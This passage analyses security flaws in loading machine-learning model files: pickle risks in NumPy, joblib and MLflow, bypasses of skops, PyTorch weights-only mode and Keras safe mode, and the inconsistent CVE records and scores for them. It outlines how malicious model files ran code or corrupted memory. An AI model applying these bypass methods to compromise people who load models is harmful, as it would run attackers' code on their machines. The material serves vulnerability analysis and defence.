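People had suggested changing the default for `allow_pickle` before the CVE existed. In the discussion, the developers first planned to show a warning for one or two releases, because laboratories share object arrays and some older NumPy versions lacked the option, but they ended up moving faster. Harris's *NumPy 1.16.3 release* announced a version in April 2019 that set `allow_pickle` to False by default. NumPy's release notes list the change as backwards incompatible and give the CVE as the reason. The 1.16 series was the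 last to support Python 2.7, so Python 2.7 users would have missed a change made in 1.17.

The public records took much longer to update. MITRE's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) is still tagged as disputed, and until 21 July 2025 its description covered only "NumPy 1.16.0 and earlier", which left out two later releases with the old default. It now covers all versions before 1.16.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019), on a site that collects CVE data, lists a critical score of 9.8 alongside Red Hat's "moderate" rating and states that no vendor fix or workaround is available.

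AlmaLinux's *numpy-1.14.3-CVE-2019-6446.patch* backports the new default to its much older NumPy 1.14.3. A scanner that only compares version numbers will therefore flag a copy that already has the fix.

### Two joblib records with no fix

joblib, one of the pickle-based packages that people use to save scikit-learn models, is designed for objects that contain large arrays. MITRE's *CVE-2020-13092* states that scikit-learn "through 0.23.0" can execute commands from an untrusted file passed to `joblib.load()`. The function belongs to joblib, but the record names scikit-learn. The record is disputed on the ground that the function "is documented as unsafe" and that users are responsible for using it securely.

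Taken literally, the description implies that scikit-learn 0.23.1 is safe, but loading a malicious joblib file runs its code in any version of scikit-learn. Debian's *CVE-2020-13092* reflects this. In December 2026 it listed even scikit-learn 1.9.0 as vulnerable and unfixed, with the urgency "unimportant". A scanner that follows the description drops the alert after an upgrade to 0.23.1, although the risk is unchanged, while a scanner that follows Debian's record keeps reporting it after every upgrade.

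In 2024 another reporter pointed to a method in joblib 1.4.2 that unpickles arrays of objects, and the report became CVE-2024-34997. Someone wrote a patch modelled on NumPy's, with an option that was off by default. In the public issue about the report, *an unsafe use of pickle*, a joblib maintainer replied that a plain `pickle.load` does the same thing with a simpler file, asked why joblib should guard only the nested case, and then closed the issue.

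The maintainer was right about the limits of that patch. NumPy could switch pickle off because numerical arrays don't need it, but joblib uses pickle for the whole saved object. An attacker blocked from putting a harmful call inside an array could put it elsewhere in the same file. To protect users from malicious files, joblib would have to restrict pickle throughout or adopt a different format.

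MITRE's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024) records the maintainers' objection that joblib uses the method only when caching trusted content, alongside a score of 7.5 from CISA. Linux distributions then had to decide what to tell their own users:

- Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024) lists six releases as not affected.
- Debian's *CVE-2024-34997* lists joblib as vulnerable up to version 1.5.3, with the comment "Negligible security impact".
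- SUSE's *CVE-2024-34997* rates the flaw important, at 7.8, but SUSE closed its ticket without a fix.
- For Red Hat, Sampaio (2024), in *CVE-2024-34997 python-joblib*, noted that Python's documentation already warned about pickle and that joblib planned no fix, then opened tickets for two Fedora packages anyway.

The maintainers' best argument is that these CVEs produce alerts that users can't usefully act on. Rapid7's *Debian* (2024), an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, gives the joblib flaw a severity of 9 and lists no fix. An administrator who gets this alert on a Debian machine can't clear it by upgrading. They can remove joblib and any software that needs it, or write an exception for a flaw that Debian considers negligible. Neither makes anyone safer, and people who see many such alerts may start to ignore the ones that matter.

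joblib's maintainers have since written down what they will and won't treat as a flaw. According to joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, the package makes safety guarantees only for files that users produced themselves. Reports that start from a malicious joblib file are out of scope, and the maintainers won't try to restrict pickle, because they consider such restrictions "fragile by design". They may still fix behaviour that is surprising or unnecessarily dangerous. They recommend skops, a different format, for models from outside.

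This position is clear and defensible, but people also use joblib files in unintended ways. The same page says that joblib is not meant for distributing models to end users, and its main example is a scikit-learn model on a server. A team that has saved a model that way may later give the file to someone else. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* also lists joblib as a way to save a model, but warns that users must absolutely trust the file's source.

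### MLflow: one person uploads, another loads

It is harder to judge whether to trust a model when it comes from a shared registry. Teams use MLflow, an open-source platform, to record their experiments and store the resulting models. One person "logs" a model to a server under a name, and a colleague later loads it by name and version number. MLflow finds the files and calls the right loading code, so the colleague may not know that they are loading a pickle.

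*MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes ten flaws, CVE-2024-37052 to CVE-2024-37061. Eight concern loading a stored model: two for scikit-learn (one for pickle and one for the related cloudpickle) and one each for PyTorch, TensorFlow, LightGBM, pmdarima, LangChain and MLflow's general "PyFunc" type. In each case, the attacker uploads a model containing a harmful object, which runs code on the machine of anyone who loads the model. The oldest of these flaws, in the PyTorch loader, dates to MLflow 0.5.0.

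HiddenLayer scored every flaw at 8.8, assuming that the attacker needs no account and that the victim has to take some action. The first assumption fits a server that anyone on the network can write to. If the server requires a login, the attacker must have or steal an account with permission to upload.

Even so, the eight loading flaws are the reporters' strongest case. Permission to store a model should not give someone control over the laptops of all the colleagues who load it. A shared registry often contains a trust boundary, a point where data passes between people or systems with different levels of trust. A warning to load only trusted files is of limited use here, because a registry exists so that people can load one another's models. Pickles are also harder to inspect than the scripts colleagues share, which maintainers could cite as a comparable risk. A careful person can read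 a script before running it, but reading a pickle takes special tools.

The other two CVEs are less convincing. For CVE-2024-37060, the attacker shares an MLflow project that contains a malicious pickle and a Python script that loads it. A victim who runs the project is already running the attacker's script, so the pickle gives the attacker no new abilities. For CVE-2024-37061, MLflow runs a command named in a project file, with no pickle involved. Reports like these support the maintainers' complaint that some CVEs merely describe what a tool is meant to do.

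HiddenLayer reported the MLflow flaws on 20 December 2023 through the channel specified in MLflow's security policy, then followed up by email and on LinkedIn. Its timeline shows only one reply from the maintainers, who acknowledged receipt on 27 February 2024, almost ten weeks after the report. The grace period ended on 19 March, 90 days after the report, but HiddenLayer waited until 4 June to publish and gave the maintainers five days' notice. Before publication, the maintainers could have argued that MLflow was working as intended, or added a warning.

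Because no release removed the behaviour, the databases had no fixed version to list, and their entries have become inconsistent. OSV's *MLFlow unsafe deserialization* (2024) describes the PyTorch flaw as affecting "version 0.5.0 or newer", but its list of affected versions stops at 3.4.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1643* (2026), which covers scikit-learn models, stops at 2.14.1, although the Python database published it in July 2026. These limits probably reflect the newest release when someone last checked. Users who upgrade past them no longer get an alert, even though they are still at risk.

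Safety, which runs another vulnerability database, recommends upgrading MLflow to version "0.0.1 or higher" to fix the PyFunc flaw (CVE-2024-37054). According to HiddenLayer, the flaw first appeared in 0.9.0, so every affected version already meets this recommendation.

### What MLflow does now

MLflow still runs code from stored models by default. Version 3.18.0, the newest release in November 2026, lets an operator forbid this by setting `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION` to false. According to MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, the setting defaults to true for backward compatibility.

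Under this setting, MLflow blocks pickled models, models that come with their own code, and every model loaded through the general function `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model()`. Changing the file format alone can't make that function safe, because a PyFunc model specifies the Python module that loads it. Users have to call the loading function for the model type instead, such as `mlflow.pytorch.load_model()`.

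MLflow announced formats that avoid pickle in its release notes for version 3.11.1. According to the documentation, a coming release will make such formats the default, though one passage describes skops as already the default for scikit-learn. PyTorch models can use the pt2 format, but PyTorch's loader reads parts of a pt2 file with unrestricted pickle. MLflow therefore checks the file's contents before loading it when an operator has forbidden model code, a check that requires PyTorch 2.10 or later.

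For LangChain and custom Python models, the alternative to pickle is a Python file that runs when someone loads the model. The uploader's code still runs, but a reviewer can at least read it.

The setting mostly has no effect on the hosted services of Databricks, a data company that offers MLflow to customers. Pickled models and models with their own code always load there. According to MLflow's documentation, this is because Databricks protects stored models from unauthorised changes. Like a checksum, this protection doesn't help if a model was already malicious when its author uploaded it, which is the situation HiddenLayer described.

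The CVEs appear to have changed MLflow. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* attributes an earlier setting, which blocked only pickle, to a series of advisories about remote code execution. It also reports that the loader for statsmodels, a statistics package, ignored the setting and unpickled the file anyway. The maintainers cannot defend this flaw as documented behaviour, because MLflow loaded pickles even for operators who had followed the documentation and turned pickle off.

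NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* describes another MLflow flaw that depends on pickle but is easier to judge. Before version 3.11.0, MLflow created some temporary folders that other users of the same computer could write to, so another user could alter a trusted model between download and loading. A victim who had chosen the source carefully could still run an attacker's code, and MLflow could fix the problem by changing the folders' permissions.

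### A safer format, with a way around it

joblib and scikit-learn both recommend skops to people who don't trust a model's source. A skops file describes a scikit-learn model without using pickle, and the loader builds only those types of object that skops trusts by default or that the user has approved. The current documentation for skops says this prevents files from running arbitrary code.

HiddenLayer's *Model Deserialization Leads to Code Execution* (2024) describes a way around this in version 0.6 and later. A malicious file could combine two features of the format, one that fetched a Python function and one that called a function. The attack worked only if the user approved every type in the file or skipped the check by setting `trusted` to True. HiddenLayer scored the flaw at 7.8.

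HiddenLayer said that both examples in the tutorial it examined would allow the attack. The example in scikit-learn's documentation gets a list of unknown types from skops, includes a comment that the reader should investigate them, and then passes the whole list back as trusted. Someone who copies the code and skips the comment has approved everything. A maintainer could say that this user has accepted the risk, but even a reader who follows the comment needs to know which harmless-looking Python functions are dangerous in combination.

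HiddenLayer also found places where skops itself set `trusted` to True, including a command-line tool for updating old files. Anyone who ran that tool on a downloaded model had no chance to refuse anything in it. This is a flaw by almost any standard, because it doesn't depend on users being careless.

The skops developers warned in the version 0.6 documentation that the format was under heavy development and might have security issues, and that users should be careful with untrusted files. But people choose skops over joblib because they have untrusted files, so a bypass matters more in skops than the same behaviour would in joblib.

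In MLflow's skops examples, the person who saves a model also lists the extra types to trust. This is convenient among colleagues, but it seems to let the uploader decide which extra types to trust, and in HiddenLayer's scenario the uploader is the attacker.

### PyTorch writes its position down

PyTorch's developers have tried to settle such arguments in advance. The policy shipped with version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long. It asked people to report vulnerabilities and linked to a page that included a list of what not to report. By version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *Security Policy* had grown to 87 lines and had a section on secure use, covering topics that the developers do not consider vulnerabilities.

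That section begins with the principle that "Pytorch models are programs", so running an untrusted model is the same as running untrusted code. It tells users to prefer an isolated environment for untrusted models and never to load an untrusted file with weights-only mode off. It recommends safetensors as the safest format, though also the most limited. The other excluded topics are harmful inputs to a model, recovering private training data from its weights, and PyTorch's features for distributed computing.

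According to the policy, the distributed computing features, which let several machines work on one model, accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work they receive without checking who sent it. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run code. The developers say they left out authorisation and encryption for performance reasons and intend the features only for internal networks.

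A written policy saves work for finders and developers, because finders can see in advance which reports the developers will reject. Some excluded risks are hard to avoid, such as code execution in a format that can save almost any Python object. Others come from design choices, such as the lack of authorisation in the distributed features, which the developers could reverse with some loss of speed. A project can put either kind of problem out of scope by saying so in its policy, although another CNA can still assign a CVE number.

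A security policy can also help someone reporting a vulnerability. The 2.6.0 text of PyTorch's policy describes loading in weights-only mode as "secure to our knowledge". Ji'an Zhou's report of CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in that mode, as reproduced by OSV, cited PyTorch's security page as evidence that users had reason to consider the mode safe. The advice about weights-only mode appears in a section whose topics supposedly don't count as vulnerabilities, but the developers treated the flaw as one and fixed it.

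## PyTorch: two failures of weights-only loading

PyTorch's developers considered weights-only mode secure because it replaces Python's pickle loader with a much stricter one. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found two flaws in it. The first, published in 2025, let some files bypass the stricter loader. The second, published in 2026, let a file corrupt the program's memory even when the stricter loader handled it.

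### A stricter unpickler

PyTorch programs read saved models with the function `torch.load`. Version 1.13 added an option called `weights_only`, which was off by default. The description of that change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, lists what a file may contain when the option is on: numbers, strings, lists, dictionaries and a few other basic types, plus tensors and the storages that hold their numbers.

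With the option on, `torch.load` uses a separate unpickler, written in Python and based on the one in Python's standard library. Debian's copy of the PyTorch 2.6.0 version, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, accepts 34 opcodes and stops with an error at any other. `FRAME` and `STACK_GLOBAL` are not among the 34, so the pickled date from the opcode table above would fail at its second opcode. PyTorch's own files use version 2 of the pickle format, which has neither opcode.

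The biggest difference is in `GLOBAL`, the opcode that fetches a function or class by name. Python's loader imports whatever module the file specifies, while the weights-only unpickler looks the name up in a dictionary that the developers filled in advance, without importing anything. This allow-list contains PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, twelve functions that rebuild tensors, and some general Python types such as `set` and `OrderedDict`. Any other name causes an error. The unpickler checks the list again before `REDUCE` calls a function, and makes similar checks for the opcodes that create objects or fill in their attributes.

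Users can extend the list with `add_safe_globals`, or for one block of code with `safe_globals`. Four modules stay blocked even if a user approves functions from them: `os`, `sys`, and the two modules through which `os` reaches the operating system. The unpickler accepts any other function the user has approved, even a dangerous one. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a tool that users can run before loading a file to list the unapproved functions it needs, but warns that the tool can miss types that the pickle builds during loading.

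### On by default from version 2.6.0

For several years, weights-only loading was off by default, so people had to know about the option to benefit from it. In version 2.4, PyTorch began warning that the default would change, and it turned the mode on by default in 2.6.0, released on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*. In the forum post *BC-Breaking Change*, the maintainer mikaylagawarecki cited a recent attack at ByteDance, where an intern had disrupted model training partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints, the copies of a model that a program saves during training. The maintainer expected the new default to improve safety "incrementally".

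A file that holds only a dictionary of ordinary tensors loads as before. A file containing a whole model object now fails to load, and PyTorch recommends turning weights-only mode off for it. Files with NumPy arrays or special tensor types need additions to the allow-list. People who can't edit the program that calls `torch.load` can set one environment variable to force the mode on for every call, or another to turn it off only for calls that don't specify the option.

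The error message after a failed load weakens the new default somewhat. In Debian's copy of the 2.6.0 source, the message lists two remedies for a function that isn't on the list. Users can run `torch.load` again with the mode off, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, or they can approve the function. The message includes a warning to do either only if the file's source is trusted, but someone in a hurry may skip it, and a malicious file produces the same message as a harmless old one.

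### CVE-2025-32434: files that went to a different loader

`torch.load` reads several generations of file format, so it first detects which one a file uses. Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has saved models as ZIP archives, with a pickle in one entry and the tensor data in others. Very old versions used tar archives. Another format, TorchScript, stores a model's methods as well as its weights, so that the model can run in a C++ program without Python.

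The restricted unpickler protected users only if `torch.load` used it to read the file. In source code from before 2.6.0, `torch.load` passed any TorchScript archive to `torch.jit.load` without checking `weights_only`. PyTorch warned users that the file looked like a TorchScript archive, but not that `weights_only` had no effect.

*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk by Zhou and Song (2025) at the security conference DEF CON, describes how Zhou found the flaw. The two say they noticed that weights-only mode supported TorchScript, studied how TorchScript worked, and found several vulnerabilities that eventually let them run code. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a machine-written summary of a related talk, adds that TorchScript has more than 2,000 built-in operations and that the researchers used ones that read and write files. A program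 that can write files of an attacker's choice can often be made to run code. The pickle allow-list didn't prevent this because TorchScript has its own set of operations.

The patch that the advisory links to concerns the tar format instead. It makes `torch.load` raise an error when given an old tar archive in weights-only mode. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) accordingly describes the flaw as affecting only tar files. Fedora Linux tracks it in *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (Hanwate, 2025), where the contributor Alexander Lent explained that PyTorch had no safe way to load a tar archive but loaded it anyway.

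The tar loader used the restricted unpickler for the pickles inside the archive, so a tar file did not give an attacker unrestricted unpickling. But the loader also unpacked files onto the disk and built tensors from sizes stated in the archive, and the unpickler does not control those steps. TorchScript therefore looks like the more direct route to running code, and the finders described that route.

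Version 2.6.0 closes both routes by refusing TorchScript and tar archives in weights-only mode. Someone who relies on the patch linked in the advisory could miss the TorchScript check. *Fix CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch 2.5.1* (Lent, 2025) adapts that patch for Fedora's older copy of PyTorch and adds only the tar check. Unless another patch covers TorchScript, a copy of 2.5.1 with this change would still pass a TorchScript archive to the unrestricted loader, even though its changelog listed the CVE as fixed.

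Refusing these files protects users only when they load them in weights-only mode. Anyone who needs an old TorchScript model can still turn the mode off or call `torch.jit.load` directly, and then has no protection from a malicious file. PyTorch has since started to retire the format, deprecating `torch.jit` in the 2.10.0 release notes and directing users to newer tools, including `torch.export`.

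TorchScript came up again at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers used a TorchScript file to reach a memory flaw despite weights-only mode, and attacked a live installation of the search software OpenSearch. The newsletter doesn't give the PyTorch version, but `torch.load` has refused such files in this mode since version 2.6.0, so the installation may have used an older release.

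### The fix came out 79 days before the advisory

PyTorch released version 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw, on 29 January 2025. GitHub reserved the CVE number on 8 April, according to the copy of the CVE record in Lutra Security's field guide, and published the advisory on 18 April. For 79 days this was a silent fix, a security patch without an advisory, so users received no alert telling them to install it.

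A delay like this can be deliberate, because it gives people time to upgrade before attackers read a description of the flaw. But PyTorch's source code is public, so an attacker could compare 2.5.1 with 2.6.0 and find two new error messages about weights-only mode. The advisory gives no date for Zhou's report, so it is unclear whether the developers chose to wait. They may have blocked these formats while preparing the new default, and only later learned that someone could run code through them.

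The flaw most affected users who had followed the advice to set `weights_only=True` and believed that this made strangers' files safe to open. It made little difference to users who called `torch.load` with its default settings before 2.6.0, because they had no protection anyway. PyTorch announced the new default in 2.6 as "an important security improvement", which gave users who had already turned the mode on little reason to upgrade quickly.

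After the advisory, someone who couldn't upgrade from version 2.1.2 asked on PyTorch's developer forum how to fix the flaw in that version. They had tried to copy ten changes from 2.6.0 but ran into a series of errors. Someone replied in the thread, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, that a backport made little sense for such an old version, and that the CVE matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they generally shouldn't do. That advice is sound for a laboratory that loads only its own files, but less helpful to anyone who turned on weights-only mode because they had to open files from elsewhere.

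### CVE-2026-24747: permitted types, wrong sizes

In the next flaw, PyTorch did pass the file to the restricted unpickler. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists two causes, each of which could corrupt memory in versions before 2.10.0.

One cause lies in the opcodes `SETITEM` and `SETITEMS`, which store a value under a key, as in the Python statement `x[k] = v`. Pickle normally uses them to fill dictionaries, but other types, including tensors, accept the same notation and handle it with their own code. In the 2.6.0 source, the opcodes that append an item first checked that they were appending to a list, but `SETITEM` and `SETITEMS` did not check for a dictionary. A file could therefore use them on another type of object and damage the heap, the area of memory where a program keeps most of its data.

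The other cause is a mismatch of sizes. A PyTorch pickle refers to each storage by a key and records how many numbers it holds, but the numbers themselves, which are the weights, sit in a separate entry of the ZIP archive. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, explains that PyTorch did not compare the recorded size with the actual data. Suppose a pickle gives the size as 250,000 four-byte numbers, a million bytes in all, but the entry holds only 16 bytes. PyTorch would reserve a small piece of memory but return a tensor of the recorded size. The remaining 999,984 bytes of the tensor would overlap memory that the program uses for other data, so reading the tensor could reveal that data and writing to the tensor could change it.

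An allow-list can't prevent this, because it controls only which functions a file may call, and the harm comes from the values the file passes to them. A file with a false size calls the same functions as any legitimate model, so PyTorch can't remove those functions from the list without making every model unloadable. A scanner that searches for forbidden function names wouldn't find anything suspicious either.

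A wrong size can lead to code execution because PyTorch does much of its work in C++. Python raises an error if a program tries to read the tenth item of a list of five. C++ usually reads or writes whatever is at that place in memory, unless a programmer has added a check. If an attacker can overwrite memory that determines which instructions run next, they can take control of the program without importing `os.system` or anything else. To prevent this, a loader must check not only names but also that the target of an opcode has the right type and that a declared size fits the data. Loaders for safer formats need such checks too. For example, a safetensors header states the shape and position of each tensor, and a poorly written loader could use those values without checking them.

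An attacker usually finds it harder to run code through memory corruption than by naming a function in a pickle, because operating systems place data at unpredictable addresses and a failed attempt may just crash the program. The advisory accordingly says only that the flaw can "potentially" lead to code execution. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024* (2025) calls the flaw "fully weaponized" and a danger to any service that lets people upload and run PyTorch models, even one with extra security measures.

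### A public issue four months before the CVE

Zhou's finding appeared on PyTorch's public bug tracker long before it had a CVE number. Positive Technologies dates the flaw to 17 September 2025 and credits "Azraelxuemo", Zhou's online name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | The flaw becomes public |
| 27 October 2025 | PyTorch's developers document the limits of weights-only mode |
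| 23 December 2025 | Inga Cherny of the security company Cato Networks privately reports the size mismatch |
| 21 January 2026 | PyTorch releases version 2.10.0 with the fix |
| 26 January 2026 | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| 27 January 2026 | GitHub publishes the advisory and the CVE record |
| 29 January 2026 | PyTorch's security team closes Cherny's report as out of scope |

The flaw was public for 126 days before users could install a fixed release, and the advisory came six days after that release. The release date comes from PyTorch (2026), and the dates for the CVE come from MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026).

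Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a flaw's details secret until a fix exists, but a public issue reveals them immediately. Attackers who watch the bug tracker can start work at once. Most users don't watch it, and in this case their alert tools had no record of the flaw yet. The usual 90-day deadline also no longer serves a purpose, because the finder has nothing left to publish. If this flaw had followed that schedule from 17 September, the details would have become public in mid-December.

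A public issue lets anyone propose a patch, and users who see it can protect themselves straight away. MITRE's record links to issue 163105 and patch 163122. GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in a single sequence, so someone probably proposed the patch very soon after the issue appeared, but users waited a long time for a release that contained it.

Cherny's description of the size mismatch matches the second cause in the advisory, but the PyTorch team received it three months after the issue became public. The team closed the report two days after GitHub published a CVE for what appears to be the same flaw. Cherny's April 2026 article gives no CVE number for the flaw and does not mention version 2.10.0, so readers learn that weights-only mode is unsafe but not that they can install a fix.

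The decision to call the report out of scope may reflect a change made in October 2025. According to the history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, Mikayla Gawarecki added the limits of weights-only mode to the security policy and the `torch.load` documentation. In version 2.6.0, the warning in that documentation made an exception for calls with `weights_only=True`. The current text, PyTorch's *torch.load*, warns against ever loading data from an untrusted source, without exception. PyTorch's developers thus promise less than when Zhou reported the first flaw. They still fixed the second flaw and confirmed it with an advisory, so the answer to Cherny is hard to explain by policy alone.

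According to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), which includes NVD's data, the link to the patch is broken, but the link to the public issue works and is tagged "Exploit". Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the commit that fixed the flaw.

GitHub's advisory makes a more serious mistake by listing the affected PyPI package as `pytorch`, the empty placeholder, instead of `torch`. An alert tool that matches package names through this advisory would miss nearly every project that uses PyTorch. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), from the Python database, has the right name. It is dated 27 January, but the database numbers its records in order and published number 1643 in July, so it probably added number 2286 in July too. If so, users of tools that depend on these two databases waited more than five months for an alert.

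Those who learned of the flaw received conflicting advice. Red Hat rated it "important" and released a fix for one of its AI products. Debian called it a minor issue and left PyTorch 2.6.0 unfixed in its stable release. CISA recorded no known attacks as of 30 January. In October 2026, the statistical system EPSS estimated a 0.8% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, slightly above the median for all CVEs.

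### The same action by the victim, scored differently

To exploit either flaw, an attacker needs a victim, or a victim's program, to load a malicious file with `torch.load`. GitHub assigned both CVE numbers and supplied both severity scores, but it scored CVE-2025-32434 as requiring no user interaction and CVE-2026-24747 as requiring it.

That answer accounts for the whole difference in score under CVSS 3.1. The Python database's string for the first flaw and GitHub's string for the second differ only in user interaction, which is `UI:N` (none) for the first, scored 9.8, and `UI:R` (required) for the second, scored 8.8. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) treats the first flaw as requiring user interaction, like the second.

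Either answer is defensible, depending on whether a person or an automatic service loads the file. But that applies equally to both flaws, so the facts about the victim don't justify scoring one as more dangerous than the other.

A better reason to score the memory flaw lower is that an attacker may have to get past protections such as unpredictable memory addresses, which arguably makes the attack complex. GitHub rated the complexity as low. With high complexity and a required user action, the formula gives 7.5. Positive Technologies would presumably object, since it claims that working attacks exist.

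### Files that choose unrestricted pickle

Another loading flaw, in `torch.export.load`, became public in March 2026. The function reads `.pt2` files, the format of `torch.export`, which PyTorch recommends as a replacement for TorchScript. ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, reported that the function had no setting to enforce safe loading. If the file's configuration listed its weights as pickled, or if an error occurred at a certain point, the function fell back to loading with weights-only mode off. An attacker who wrote the file could therefore choose the unsafe loader. CVE-2025-32434 had a similar cause, because the type of file determined whether the restriction applied.

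The report went to VulDB, a vulnerability database and CNA, on 7 March. Its source was a proposed patch on PyTorch's public site, so the details were again public before a CVE existed. VulDB accepted the report two weeks later, and the flaw became CVE-2026-4538. OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* (2026) states that the project had not yet responded to the patch and that an exploit was public.

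The scores for this flaw differ far more than those for the other two. VulDB gave it 1.9, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) lists 7.8.

| Flaw | Source of score | Where the attacker can be | Action by a user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | GitHub | Anywhere on the network | Not needed | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) |
| CVE-2026-24747 | GitHub | Anywhere on the network | Needed | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) |
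| CVE-2026-4538 | VulDB | On the same machine | Not needed | 1.9 (CVSS 4.0) |
| CVE-2026-4538 | Python database | On the same machine | Not needed | 7.8 (CVSS 3.1) |

VulDB assumed that an attack would do little damage to data or availability, whereas the Python database assumed the maximum. The higher estimate fits the report better, because code that runs with the user's permissions can read and change anything the user can. Both databases assumed that the attacker has an account on the victim's machine, but a stranger can publish a `.pt2` file online just as easily as a checkpoint for `torch.load`.

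OSV lists only version 2.10.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. A user who upgrades will stop getting the alert, even if PyTorch's developers have not changed the loader.

PyTorch's developers have added at least one more check on values to `torch.load`. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only some of its numbers and their positions. If a file gave a position outside the tensor, a later calculation could read from the wrong part of memory. According to the current documentation, weights-only mode now always checks these positions, which may slow the loading of large files.

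## Keras: repeated bypasses of safe mode

Keras, a library for building neural networks, mostly avoids pickle and rebuilds a model from a text description of its layers. Its safe mode, on by default, is meant to refuse Python code stored in a model file. But between March 2025 and July 2026, researchers published eight CVEs describing ways to run code through a Keras model or layer description.

### Layers, weights and Lambda

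In a `.keras` archive, `config.json` describes how the layers connect and gives each layer's Python module, class name and settings. Another file holds the weights, usually in HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays. *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025), by JFrog, which sells software-security tools, explains that `load_model` turns the configuration into Python objects piece by piece. In models whose layers branch and merge, Keras also calls the layers while it connects them, so a layer's code can run before anyone uses the model.

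A Lambda layer lets a developer add a small calculation that no built-in layer performs, such as dividing every pixel value by 255. The Keras documentation, as quoted in HiddenLayer's *Models are code*, says the layer exists so that "arbitrary expressions can be used as a Layer". Keras saves the layer's function as bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python executes. Unlike a pickle, which stores only a function's name, a Lambda layer can contain the code itself, including code that deletes files.

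With safe mode on, the loader raises an error when it finds stored bytecode. Keras's *Whole model saving & loading* defines the option as a way to "disallow unsafe lambda deserialization" and says it applies only to the newest file format. The definition does not mention functions that a file refers to by name instead of storing their code.

### CVE-2024-3660: no check in older versions and formats

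Keras added safe mode in version 2.13. Earlier versions loaded Lambda layers without any check. *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), reported this as CVE-2024-3660 in April 2024. Google, which develops Keras and the related library TensorFlow, did not consider it a vulnerability, because TensorFlow's security documentation already compared untrusted models to untrusted code. CERT/CC published the CVE anyway to give users a reason to upgrade. JFrog describes safe mode as a response to this CVE, but version 2.13 came out in 2023, before the CVE was published.

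CERT/CC pointed out in the same notice that even new versions did not check models in two older formats, TensorFlow's SavedModel and the HDF5 (`.h5`) files that Keras once used for whole models. CERT/CC separately advised people to use the new format, but someone who only installed 2.13 and left safe mode on could still run an attacker's code by opening an `.h5` file.

Keras also made at least one fix without publishing an advisory. Digregorio and colleagues found that in January 2025 Keras stopped loading certain weight files with NumPy's pickle option on. NumPy had turned that option off by default in 2019. Someone had reported the problem to Huntr in February 2024, but Huntr appears to have rejected the report.

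### CVE-2025-1550: functions named in the configuration

The safe-mode check looked for stored bytecode, but `config.json` could also name a function already on the victim's machine, which Keras would import from whatever module the file specified. Digregorio and colleagues found that if the name referred to an ordinary function instead of a layer class, Keras made no further checks. A file could therefore use a function that starts other programs in place of a layer, and supply its arguments through the connections between layers.

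JFrog's researchers used a Lambda layer that referred to a function by name instead of containing its code. Keras always passed a tensor as the first argument, which ruled out most functions an attacker would want. But Python's standard library has a harmless-looking function that accepts a tensor as its first argument and calls any other function passed to it, including one that runs shell commands.

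GCVE's *GHSA-48G7-3X6R-XFHP* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory from 11 March 2025, confirms that the attack worked with safe mode on and lists 3.9 as the first fixed version, which accepts only names from Keras and three closely related packages. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists an affected range that stops just before 3.8.0, so a scanner that relies on it would not flag 3.8.0 as vulnerable.

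### CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906: Keras's own functions

JFrog published a way around the fix on 12 March, one day after the advisory. Keras includes a function that downloads a file from a web address into any folder the caller chooses. The new check allowed this function because it belongs to Keras. An attacker could use it in a model to overwrite files, for example to install their own key in the file SSH uses to authorise remote logins.

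This became CVE-2025-8747. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) gives 3.11.0 as the first fixed version and 12 August as the publication date, 153 days after JFrog publicly described the method. Users who relied on alerts received none about it in that time. The advisory suggests an option to refuse all Lambda layers, a review of Keras's packages for dangerous functions, and a list of functions that the user permits.

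Digregorio and colleagues independently reported the download flaw as a step in a more direct attack, which became CVE-2025-9906. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-76* (2025), a model file could call the Keras function that turns off safe mode for the whole program, then include a Lambda layer with stored code. The loader reads the file in order, so safe mode was already off when it reached the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists 3.11.0 as the fixed version for this flaw too.

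The fix requires any object that a file names to be a `KerasSaveable`, the general type for things Keras can save. This excludes ordinary functions. The developers also blocked several internal functions by name.

### CVE-2025-9905: an option with no effect

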